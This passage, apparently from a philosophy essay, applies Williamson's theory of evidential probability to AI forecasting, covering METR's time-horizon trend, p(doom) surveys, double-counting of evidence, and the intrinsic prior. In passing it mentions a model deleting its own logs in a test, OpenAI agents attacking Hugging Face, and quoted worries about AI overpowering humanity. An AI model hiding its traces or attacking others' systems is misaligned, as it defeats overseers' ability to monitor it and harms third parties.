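When the horizon would be 19 hours under unlimited growth, it would be 16 hours on the S-curve. METR could not detect that difference, since its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. But two years later, the horizon would be about 900 hours if it kept doubling every 131 days, compared with 90 hours on the S-curve.

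METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data so far are therefore about equally probable whether there is a ceiling of 100 hours or no ceiling, and conditionalising on them hardly changes the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities.

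In this respect, the trend differs from the best cases of learning a law by induction. Goodman and Salow argue that someone who picks a fair or a two-headed coin without looking, as Ana did from her drawer, can know that it is two-headed after it lands heads 100 times in a row. A fair coin would do this with a probability of 1 in 2^100, so the tosses all but eliminate the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Seven years of rising horizons don't come close to ruling out a ceiling that still lies ahead.

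Progress has already outpaced a related trend. *Think Fast* measured models' time horizon on tasks they solve without first writing out their reasoning, and fitted a curve to data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median prediction was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even 8 minutes is more than a year ahead of the prediction.

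Other measurements have risen more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But AI still seems to be improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

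Extending that rise also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Another doubling would bring success to 92% by May 2027, and a third doubling would bring it to 184%, which is impossible. If the odds of success grow by a constant factor instead, success would reach 71% by May 2027. Both curves pass through the two observed points.

### Claims about the future that are loose enough to know

Some claims about future AI don't depend on the shape of the curve. One is that at the end of 2028 there will still be AI systems that can do what the best systems can do now. Many computers hold copies of these models, and many people know how to train new ones. If the copies and the expertise all disappeared, there would have to be an explanation, such as a war or a worldwide campaign of destruction. A ban on training new models wouldn't be enough. The claim therefore passes Smith's test, and on the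 generous reading people know it if it is true.

The claim that the public will still have access to systems this capable is less certain, because companies can withdraw their models. When METR changed its tasks in January, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

The claim that some AI system will be able to do tasks in a year's time that none can do today is a stronger candidate for knowledge. Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that companies already have unreleased models that are better than the public ones. Progress would have to stop almost at once for the claim to be false. People may know it on the generous reading of knowledge, but on the cautious reading it is only very probable, since governments or companies could deliberately stop development.

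The precise extrapolation isn't knowledge on either reading. Suppose a forecaster believes that the horizon will be 760 hours in two years, and she turns out to be exactly right. She still didn't know it, because she would have believed the same if a chip shortage had held the horizon to 400 hours or a better training method had raised it to 1,500, and either could easily have happened.

On Goodman and Salow's account, a person can rule out only the least probable answers to a question, so her claim would have to be loose. Suppose that, on her evidence, the number of doublings in the next two years follows a bell curve with a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 2. At their threshold of 0.99, she can believe only that there will be between about 0.4 and 10.8 doublings, which puts the horizon between about 21 and 27,000 hours.

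This affects her p(doom). Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% if the horizon passes 1,000 hours within two years and at 0.5% if it doesn't. Her estimate is then 5% if she takes the 89-day trend as known and 0.5% if she takes the 196-day trend as known. If she takes neither as known and thinks there is a 40% chance that the horizon will pass 1,000 hours in that time, her estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%.

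### What a survey adds to a person's evidence

When AI Impacts reports a median answer of 10%, a reader learns that about half the respondents answered 10% or more, but not that the probability of AI catastrophe is 10% for her or anyone else. The respondents reported their credences, which may not have matched even their own evidential probabilities.

The median also doesn't combine what the respondents knew. Suppose two people each have one of the two reports in Williamson's example of the random number from 1 to 100. Each would give a probability of 25/26 that the number is odd, so the median would be 25/26, although the two reports together show that the number is 50. The same could happen with AI researchers if one knows how a company's newest model behaves and another knows how its safeguards work.

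A survey's result also depends on who answers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers would put the risk at 10% or more. If 30% of these 300 reply and only 10% of the others do, there will be 90 replies of 10% or more and 70 lower ones. The median reply will then be at least 10%, although 70% of the researchers think the risk is lower. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions this kind of bias as a criticism of AI Impacts' survey.

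A large number of respondents doesn't cure errors that they share. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are worth about two. The essay gives reasons to expect shared errors about AI. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

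Forecasters' records on other questions may not show whom to trust about very unlikely events. The essay illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better on the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. If they forecast the same events, they would still need about 100,000, on a rough calculation.

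A good forecasting record can't show whether someone's 1% estimate should have been one in a million. Records are more useful for checking larger estimates, since a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to events that happen 1% of the time will have a clearly poor record after a few dozen questions. But someone who forecasts elections well might forecast AI badly, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

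Forecasts of AI capabilities have a track record, and some well-informed people have recently underestimated progress. According to thezvi, the METR team that went to Anthropic in August had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated a factor of about 2. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that progress will be slow. It is weak evidence about whether the same people underestimate the risk of catastrophe, which also depends on what goals AI systems will have and whether anyone can control them.

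### Counting one report many times

METR's estimate is an example of how quickly one source can change many forecasts. Before it appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, had a median date of about 2030 for a "superhuman AI researcher". He uses the term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% probability of reaching that point before 2029. Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They called METR's report "the single biggest source" of the change.

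Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Cotra thinks that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop of self-improvement could easily overpower humanity. She works at METR and is married to Christiano. The magazine describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind the general alarm.

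Suppose a reader starts with a p(doom) of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks that METR's finding is three times as probable if doom is coming as if it isn't. The finding raises her odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. She then reads three alarmed forecasts and multiplies by three for each, which gives 81 to 19, or 81%. Her mistake is to ask how probable each forecast is if doom is coming, when she should ask how probable it is given doom and what she has already learned. For a second piece of evidence, the correct factor is

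P(e2 | h and e1) / P(e2 | not-h and e1)

If the three forecasters only worked out the implications of METR's findings, then once METR had published, their forecasts were equally likely whether or not doom is coming. Each factor is then 1, and she should stay at 14%. In practice, forecasters add some judgment and information of their own, so the right figure is probably somewhat different from 14%, but it is far from 81%.

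Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice by updating on each other's estimates. Say Ana and Ben both start at 1%, and Ana finds evidence that multiplies the odds by 5, raising her estimate to 4.8%. Ben has no new evidence, but he trusts Ana and moves to 4.8% too. If Ana then treats Ben's rise as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by 5 again, she reaches 20%, even though his rise was based only on her evidence.

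Published surveys can influence later forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023, rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody can wait for an extinction question to resolve. The essay on unreliable probabilities points out that the tournament's published medians now give anyone in a similar exercise an obvious guess at what the others will say. If a later median is close to the earlier one, that may be because participants looked up the published figure.

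A reader who counts METR's report only once still has to decide how unexpected it was. Since P(h and e) can't exceed P(h), learning evidence e can multiply the probability of a hypothesis h by at most 1/P(e). Kokotajlo had given about a 4% probability to benchmark progress accelerating as it did, so the acceleration could have raised his probability for some hypotheses up to 25-fold. For someone who had given it 80%, the limit is 1.25-fold. thezvi makes a similar point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. He thinks that many who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months before.

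### What a speaker who does not know can pass on

A person can usually learn a fact from someone's word only if the speaker knows it. An exception is a press officer who reads out a test result that she wrongly takes for a misprint. She doesn't believe the figure and so doesn't know it, but her listeners can learn it from her because the people who wrote the statement knew it. Even in such cases, either the speaker or a source the speaker relies on has to know the fact. When an expert says that AI will destroy humanity, neither the expert nor the expert's sources know that it will, so a listener can't come to know it by trusting the expert.

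METR's November report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a less extreme case. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report. According to Infobae, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's index of test scores (interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR does not claim to know that the 80% figure is correct, so readers can't come to know it from METR.

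The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this while the main evidence is secret. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has told them that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He is in a position to know that AI is speeding up the research, so on the generous reading his audience can know it too.

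A stated p(doom) can be informative even when the speaker doesn't know whether doom is coming. If she is sincere, her listeners learn her credence. If she has evidence they lack, a high figure may be a sign that the evidence is alarming, but it may also reflect a gloomy temperament or the views of people around her. Listeners who can't tell these explanations apart should adjust their own estimates only a little.

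She gains more from the facts and arguments behind it. If an Anthropic employee can say that a certain model deleted its own logs in a certain test, and knows that it did, the listener can add this to her evidence. Hearing it again from ten others who got it from the same employee does no harm, because

P(h | e and e) = P(h | e)

Double counting becomes possible only when people pass on their figures without the facts that produced them.

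The 2022 tournament is the closest test of this remedy. AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, spent months exchanging reasons and could earn money by persuading others. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The organisers reported that few participants had changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

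On Williamson's formula, if the two groups had come to know the same things, at least one group's median was far from the probability their evidence supported. They may not have come to know the same things, since people can hear an argument without coming to know its premises. But if much of the disagreement would remain even after the groups shared all their evidence, that part must come from how plausible each group found the hypotheses before considering any evidence.

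## The intrinsic prior: what it is and how much content it has

If the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had shared all their evidence and still disagreed, anyone who said that one group was closer to the right answer would be relying on P, the intrinsic prior. Williamson says much less about P than about evidence.

### What Williamson says P is

Williamson introduces P in the chapter on evidential probability in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, where he writes that it measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". It obeys three axioms. No proposition has a probability below 0, and every logical truth has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. P has a value for every proposition, including those nobody has considered, because it doesn't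 describe anyone's opinions.

He does not use "prior" to mean earlier in time. People may have some evidence at every moment of their lives, so P may never have been anyone's evidential probability.

Williamson argues that we cannot define P(h | e) as the confidence that a perfectly rational being with evidence e would have in h. Let p be a logical truth so complicated that, on our evidence, almost certainly nobody will ever be confident of it, and let h be the hypothesis that nobody is ever confident of p. A perfectly rational being with our evidence would be confident of h. Since p is a logical truth, h is logically equivalent to "p is true, and nobody is ever confident of p", so the being would have to be confident of that too. But then it would be confident of p, which makes h false. So no perfectly rational being could have exactly our evidence, even though h is very probable on that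 evidence.

Williamson also declines to give a formula for P. Carnap tried to derive probabilities from the logical form of sentences, and Williamson regards that programme as moribund. He describes his own characterisation of P as "blatantly vague" and accepts that what counts as intrinsically plausible can vary between contexts.

### Working without a definition

Williamson argues in defence that a vague notion can still be useful. If mathematicians had refused to work with sets until somebody defined "set" precisely, there would be no set theory. Instead they proposed axioms, and their understanding of sets improved as they used the axioms. Similarly, nobody can define possibility in purely formal terms, but we know that "A or B" is possible if and only if at least one of A and B is.

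Williamson's comparison with set theory is of limited help to him. Much of mathematics follows from the axioms of set theory, but the axioms of probability imply very little about which hypotheses are plausible. They are consistent with a P that makes it almost certain that the world began last Tuesday, with fossils and memories already in place. To rule out such a P, we have to judge that the hypothesis is implausible, and that judgment doesn't follow from the axioms.

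Subjective Bayesians seem to do without such judgments. They hold that a person may start from any prior that obeys the probability axioms, and they can define her probabilities by the bets she would accept. Williamson replies that this precise definition does not help us assess evidence, because a finite body of evidence can support almost any conclusion if the prior is eccentric enough.

The urn of ten balls illustrates his point. Either all ten are red, or nine are red and one is black. Each red draw multiplies the odds that all ten are red by 1/0.9, whatever the prior. The table gives the probability that all ten are red for three people who see the same draws.

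| Red draws in a row | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 3.6% | 0 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 0 |

The first two people agree in the end, which Bayesians describe by saying that differences between priors "wash out". But the theorems about washing out apply only in the limit, and after 100 draws the two are still far apart. The third person never learns anything from the draws.

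James Franklin, who defends the older idea that probability is a kind of logic, develops the same complaint in *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (2001). He points out that a prior above 0 but too small to recover within the lifetime of the universe is no better in practice than 0. So Bayesians have to require that every reasonable hypothesis start with an appreciable probability. They can't explain "reasonable" by the axioms, because all three priors in the table obey them. Williamson thinks Bayesians judge a prior reasonable when it fits their intuitions about how plausible hypotheses are in themselves. If so, their priors are vague in the same way as P, only with the vagueness "slightly better hidden".

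Franklin finds another such judgment in the part of Bayes' theorem that is supposed to be uncontroversial. To test the hypothesis that 90% of Texans are rich by meeting one Texan, Tex, a Bayesian needs the probability that Tex is rich if 90% of Texans are. Everyone uses 0.9, but the axioms allow any other number, and 0.9 is right only if each Texan is equally likely to be Tex.

A strict subjectivist can accept all this and say that someone who believes the world began last Tuesday has made no mistake. For everyone else, the argument shows a drawback of doing without P, but it doesn't show how much we know about P.

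### What follows from the axioms

The firmest facts about P follow from the axioms. Contradictions have probability 0, and no claim can be more probable than a claim it implies. The comparison of Hubinger's estimate with the AI Impacts survey relies on this second rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls the axioms that fix the scale largely conventional, since probabilities could just as well run from 0 to 100. Most of the axioms' content comes from the rule for adding probabilities. Williamson says the axioms are substantive claims about the quantity he has chosen to study. For example, they make probabilities real numbers, which limits how many degrees of probability there can be.

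Logically equivalent propositions always have the same probability, so P can't represent a mathematician's uncertainty about whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms. If the conjecture does follow, the claim that the axioms imply it has probability 1 before anyone finds a proof. Williamson accepts this loss of detail for the sake of mathematical simplicity.

### Indifference and the urn with three colours

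Symmetry gives P more content. The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to choose among them. For example, someone with no reason to expect one face of a six-sided die rather than another gives each a probability of 1/6.

Symmetry can settle a question even when it doesn't supply exact numbers. Franklin discusses a lawsuit, *T.N.T. Management v. Brooks*, that followed a head-on collision on a straight road. Both drivers died, nobody saw it happen, and there was almost no other evidence. The court had to decide whether the other driver was probably negligent, whether or not the plaintiff's husband was too. Let x be the probability that only the husband was negligent. By symmetry, x is also the probability that only the other driver was. Let y be the probability that both were, and assume that at least one must have been. The probability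 that the other driver was negligent is then

(x + y) / (2x + y)

which is greater than 1/2 whenever y is greater than 0. If all three possibilities have a probability of 1/3, it is 2/3. Even if neither driver may have been at fault, the answer stays above 1/2 as long as that is less probable than both being at fault. The numbers are unknown, but the comparison doesn't depend on them.

The difficulty is deciding which possibilities to treat as equally probable. Ana is about to draw a ball from an urn of white, red and blue balls, and she knows nothing about how many there are of each colour. If she divides the possibilities into white, red and blue, the probability of white is 1/3. If she divides them into white and not white, it is 1/2. The principle therefore gives two probabilities for white, but P can assign only one.

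The same thing happens with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a factory makes metal squares with sides of up to 2 metres. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the next square has a side under 1 metre is 1/2. If every area up to 4 square metres is equally probable, that probability is 1/4, because a side under 1 metre means an area under 1 square metre.

Carnap struggled with a version of the problem in which the choice of partition determines whether we can learn from experience. If each of three objects either has a certain property or lacks it, there are eight possible arrangements. If each arrangement has probability 1/8, then finding the property in the first two objects leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2, so nobody could ever learn from experience. Suppose instead that the possible totals (none, one, two or all three) are equally probable,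 as are the arrangements within each total. All three objects then have the property with probability 1/4, and only the first two have it with probability 1/12, so after two successes the probability for the third is 3/4.

Many philosophers reject the principle because of such paradoxes (Eva 2019, *Principles of Indifference*). But *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes a stronger form from a weaker one. On the stronger form, a person without evidence should give equal credence to every possibility she recognises. The weaker form applies only to propositions that her evidence treats symmetrically, and leaves open which propositions those are. The economist John Maynard Keynes defended the weaker form in 1921, and Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, has revived it.

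### White's defence of symmetry

White argues, in "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence", that the paradox arises before anyone assigns a probability. His argument applies to the urn as follows:

1. Ana's evidence supports white, red and blue equally.
2. Her evidence supports white and not white equally.
3. "Not white" amounts to "red or blue".
4. So her evidence supports red as much as white, and white as much as "red or blue".
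5. So it supports red as much as "red or blue".

The last line can't be right. Blue is a real possibility, so Ana has more reason to believe "red or blue" than to believe red. Yet none of the steps involves equal probabilities. White concludes that at least one of the first two claims is false, and that the principle of indifference isn't the source of the error.

For the urn, the second claim is the obvious one to reject, since "not white" covers two colours and Ana has no information favouring white over either of them. She would have a reason to keep the claim if she knew that someone had tossed a coin to decide whether the next ball would be white. The squares are harder because neither length nor area seems more basic. White's argument implies that we are wrong about at least one symmetry, but it doesn't identify which, so it defends the principle without showing how to apply it.

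The argument also assumes that equal support carries over from one pair to the next. Novack (2010), in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, questions this by analogy with things we can't tell apart. Two neighbouring shades of green can look the same, and so can the second and a third, although the first and third look different. "No more reason to believe either" can also mean two things: that the evidence supports both equally, or that we can't say how the two compare. Equal support carries over from pair to pair, but an inability to compare needn't. If much of our evidence is of the second kind, equal probabilities don't follow from it.

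### Franklin's logic without a formula

Franklin thinks that critics of logical probability demand too much when they ask for a single obvious number in every case. He thinks it would be enough for logical considerations to make some priors better than others. He compares this with ethics, where disagreement between cultures doesn't by itself show that all moral views are equally good. He gives three answers to the paradoxes and thinks the answers support each other.

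One is to take some priors less seriously as numbers. He borrows from Keynes the idea of the "weight" of evidence, or how much of it there is. The probability that a symmetrical-looking coin will land heads is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 after 1,000 tosses with about 500 heads, but the later figure has far more weight. A modest amount of new evidence overwhelms a prior that has little weight, so disagreement about its exact value often doesn't matter for long.

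Another is to argue about which priors are reasonable. If an unknown quantity T could be anything in a certain range, spreading probability evenly over T² may be as reasonable as spreading it evenly over T, but that is no reason to spread it evenly over T¹⁰⁰. Carnap's two priors can also be criticized, because both make the probability that every object has the property approach 0 as the number of objects grows. No finite number of observations could then make a universal law probable in an infinite universe, and Franklin considers that wrong in advance of any evidence.

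His remaining answer is that people who disagree about a prior often have different background information. We give the faces of a die equal probabilities because we know that it tumbles many times before it comes to rest, which is a positive reason not to favour any face. Franklin distinguishes this from having no reason to favour one. Only the first kind of symmetry is a strong argument, and evidence that the die is loaded can override even that.

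This answer works well for dice but badly for P. If the strong symmetries come from what we know about the physical world, they belong to K_S, and P contains only the weak ones. Franklin grants that weak symmetries may not supply precise numbers. He also supports equal probabilities with a game in which Ana announces the odds at which she'll bet on each of three boxes, and an opponent then hides a bean in one of them. Equal odds minimize her greatest possible loss, because the opponent can exploit any others. But nature isn't an opponent, and the game assumes that the three boxes are the right possibilities to consider, which is what was in question with the urn.

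### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Some comparisons of probability are firm even though no symmetry or formula produces them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" provides an example. In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit our observations equally well, and conditionalising on those observations does not change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. If the green hypothesis is a thousand times as probable as the grue hypothesis now, it was also a thousand times as probable before anyone saw an emerald, unless other knowledge accounts for the difference.

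The logical form of sentences doesn't show whether "green" or "grue" is the simpler word. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but "green" can be defined with a date too. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. For this reason Williamson denies that P can be defined in terms of the form of sentences.

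Franklin replies that logic can take meaning into account. For example, everyone observed so far supports the generalisation that all humans are less than 5 metres tall. Someone 4.99 metres tall would be another instance of it, but finding them would make it almost certainly false. We know that heights vary continuously, so somebody a centimetre taller is likely to exist. Franklin thinks "green", "grue" and "less than 5 metres tall" differ in logical structure in a similar way.

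Whatever explains it, the preference for green is about as firm as any judgment about plausibility. Without it, we would have no reason to expect emeralds first examined in 2030 to be green. There is a grue-like hypothesis for every day of the next century, about 36,500 in all, and they exclude each other if someone examines a new emerald on each of those days. Their probabilities can add up to at most 1, so on average each has a probability below 1 in 36,500. The axioms guarantee this, but they also allow "all emeralds are green" to be just as improbable. We have to add the judgment that it is more probable, and nobody can say exactly how probable it is.

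### Simplicity

A preference for simple hypotheses is less secure than the preference for green. If ten measurements lie on a straight line, a scientist will expect the next one to lie on it too. Countless wavy curves fit those points equally well, so the preference for the line has to come from the prior or from knowledge of similar cases.

We have to state the preference for simplicity carefully, because a simpler hypothesis often rules out more possibilities and so is more likely to be false. Every straight line is also a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to 0, so the hypothesis that the points follow some line can't be more probable than the hypothesis that they follow some curve of this form. To apply the preference, we have to compare the line with curves in which c isn't 0.

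A mathematical argument gives limited support to something like this preference. When there are infinitely many incompatible hypotheses, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, so if we list them from simple to complicated, the probabilities must eventually become tiny. But the same is true of a list in any other order, and one very complicated hypothesis far down the list could still have a probability of 90%. We also need to know which hypotheses are simple, and a speaker of the grue language would disagree with us about that. Franklin says only that simplicity is a logical property that one may need to take into account in some circumstances.

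### Exact numbers and imprecise priors

P is weakest at giving exact numbers for complicated hypotheses. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who criticised Keynes, pointed out that nobody can say whether "that is red" makes "this is blue" more or less than 1/3 probable. Franklin agrees that there is no precise answer, because the first claim has hardly any bearing on the second. He also says that no number exists for the probability that the moon is made of green cheese given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe.

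Williamson can't say the same, because he assumes that P has a value for every proposition. This assumption seems to conflict with his remark that P is vague, but his work on vagueness offers a way to reconcile them. There he argues that a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. If "intrinsic plausibility" is vague in that way, the hypothesis about the moon has an exact probability that nobody can discover. The formula then still applies, but many readers will find this harder to believe than Franklin's answer.

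The main alternative is to replace P with a set of priors and report the range of answers they give. For Lohn's die, which has three faces that nobody has seen, the range was 1/6 to 4/6. Eva describes attempts to save the principle of indifference this way. Ana could give white and not white the same range, without having to choose between 1/3 and 1/2.

Using a set of priors still requires judgments about plausibility, because we can't learn from evidence unless we exclude some priors as too eccentric. In the urn of ten balls, suppose we include every prior that gives "all ten are red" a probability between 1% and 99%. After 100 red draws, the range is between 99.7% and almost 100%. But if we include every prior above 0 and below 1, the range after 100 red draws is still everything between 0 and 1, because some prior in the set leads to each value in that range.

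White objects to ranges with this example. Ben knows whether a claim c is true, and Ana has no idea. Ben paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, c or not-c, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with c facing up. The coin therefore landed heads if and only if c is true, so c and heads must now have the same probability for Ana.

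Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. If the probability of c ranged from 10% to 90%, conditionalising each prior on what Ana has seen leaves that range unchanged and gives heads the same range. The same would have happened if not-c had landed face up, so Ana knows before the toss that she'll lose her precise probability for heads whichever side she sees. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that c should have had a probability of 1/2 from the start.

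A defender of ranges can accept the result. Once Ana has seen the coin, asking whether it landed heads amounts to asking whether c is true, and she has poor evidence about c. It is strange that looking at the coin should always make her evidence about heads worse. But it would also be strange if complete ignorance about c supported c to exactly the same degree as knowing that a coin is fair supports heads. The case counts against ranges, but I would not call it a refutation.

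### One correct prior or many

White also defends uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports each hypothesis to exactly one degree. Permissivists hold that some bodies of evidence allow more than one answer. In "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005), White imagines someone who thinks her evidence permits her either to believe a claim or to believe its opposite. He asks why she should weigh the evidence when she could swallow a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If both beliefs are equally permissible, the pill seems no worse a guide to the truth than weighing the evidence.

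Permissivists can answer that weighing the evidence is better, by the believer's own standards, than taking a pill that gives her a belief at random. Given her prior, the evidence makes one of the beliefs more probable, and the pill might give her the other. This answers the question about the pill, but it doesn't explain why she should trust her own prior when she admits that another is just as good. *Impermissive Bayesianism* considers four of White's arguments against permissivism, along with his defence of indifference, and finds that none succeeds.

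Novack connects this dispute with the principle of indifference. In his non-numerical version, someone who has no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, shouldn't lean towards either. He argues that, given some innocuous-looking assumptions, this principle is equivalent to a version of uniqueness, and denying it is equivalent to a version of permissivism. Part of the reason is that if Ana's reasons for A and B are perfectly balanced and she may still lean towards A, she may equally lean towards B, so her evidence permits two different attitudes.

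Williamson's formula has a single P, which puts him on the side of uniqueness. He lets intrinsic plausibility depend on context, so two people in different contexts might correctly use different priors. But context-dependence alone doesn't allow two people who are in the same context and know the same things to both be right in using different priors.

If there are many permissible priors, much of his view survives. E=K doesn't mention P, so the arguments for it are unaffected. On every prior that gives a person's knowledge a probability above 0, what she knows has probability 1 on her evidence, and whatever contradicts it has probability 0. People can still lose evidence, and they can still be unable to tell what their evidence is. Fifteen red and five black draws still multiply the odds of seven red balls against five by about twelve, whatever the prior, because each hypothesis fixes the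 probability of the draws. And if every permissible prior favours green emeralds over grue ones, the evidence favours them without qualification.

If more than one prior is permissible, two people who know the same things can have different evidential probabilities for the same hypothesis, because each probability is relative to a different prior. Sometimes neither person is wrong. How much this matters depends on how widely the permissible priors differ. It hardly matters if they all give a hypothesis a probability between 2% and 3%, but if one gives it 0.1% and another 30%, the phrase "the probability on her evidence" no longer refers to anything useful.

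### A quantity that no one can compute

Nobody can calculate P(h | e) for most hypotheses that people care about. A critic can therefore say that "the evidence makes this probable" adds nothing to "this seems probable to me", and that P explains nothing.

Ramsey made a similar complaint about the logical relations that Keynes described. He couldn't perceive them, and suspected that nobody else could, since people agreed so little about them. Franklin thinks that Ramsey exaggerated the disagreement. He points out that nobody treats the fact that the vast majority of trains reach their destination as a reason to think that this one won't, and that juries usually agree when a case is clear. Ramsey said that he would find the probability one proposition gave another by imagining that he knew only the first and guessing how confident he would then be of the second. Franklin sees little difference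 between this and perceiving the relation.

The best reply is that a quantity can explain things even if nobody can work out its value. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, though for most positions nobody can calculate which. Yet "she lost because she had moved into a lost position" is a good explanation, and strong players recognise many lost positions without calculating everything that could follow. Similarly, if a woman has been skilfully framed, we can explain why the police suspected her by saying that their evidence made her guilt probable. This explanation requires only that the probability was high.

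The comparison with chess is imperfect, because the rules of chess determine the value of every position, whereas Williamson doesn't say what determines P. He can reply that we should choose a theory of evidence the way we choose a scientific theory. In his later handbook chapter, he argues that appeals to common sense don't defeat such a theory, and that a critic has to produce a better one. A rival theory that leaves out intrinsic plausibility needs another explanation of what is wrong with expecting emeralds to be blue from 2030, and the probability axioms alone don't provide one.

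This makes P a reasonable working assumption. Williamson claims no more than that, writing that he doesn't mean to smother all doubts about P and that he postulates it tentatively to see what use he can make of it. P is most useful where an explanation needs only a comparison, or where symmetry or a known proportion supplies the number. It helps least when two people agree on the evidence and differ only over how plausible a complicated hypothesis was to begin with, because even if they agree that P determines which of them is closer, they have no way of finding out.

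## The intrinsic prior applied to AI catastrophe

The intrinsic prior P is least helpful for complicated hypotheses such as AI catastrophe. How much a person's own prior matters for these hypotheses depends on how strong the evidence is.

### How much evidence overcomes a prior

Suppose Ana starts with a probability of 50% for AI catastrophe and Ben with 1%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ana's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and Ben's rise from 1:99 to 10:99.

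| Starting probability | After evidence ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming | After evidence a thousand times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

Evidence that multiplies both their odds by ten leaves Ana and Ben 82 percentage points apart, further than at the start. Evidence that multiplies them by a thousand brings the two within nine points of each other. Ana's odds stay 99 times Ben's as long as they both read the evidence in the same way. Such evidence can only push both probabilities so close to 1, or to 0, that the difference between them is too small to matter.

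Evidence that multiplies the odds by a thousand is common in everyday life. If Ben tells Ana that his birthday is 14 March, her probability for that date may jump from 1 in 365 to 99%, which multiplies the odds by about 36,000. His word is such strong evidence because he knows his birthday and would hardly ever name that date if it were wrong. Nobody knows whether AI will destroy humanity, so nobody's word can shift p(doom) in the same way.

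For other evidence e, the factor P(e | h) / P(e | not-h) can't exceed 1 / P(e | not-h). One example is the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. Suppose someone thinks that, in a world that survives AI, agents would still have had a 20% chance of making some such attack by the end of 2026. Then the attack can multiply her odds of catastrophe by at most 5. If she gives it a 60% chance in a world heading for catastrophe, the factor is 3. For the factor to reach a thousand, she would have to give the attack a probability of 0.1% or less in a world that survives AI.

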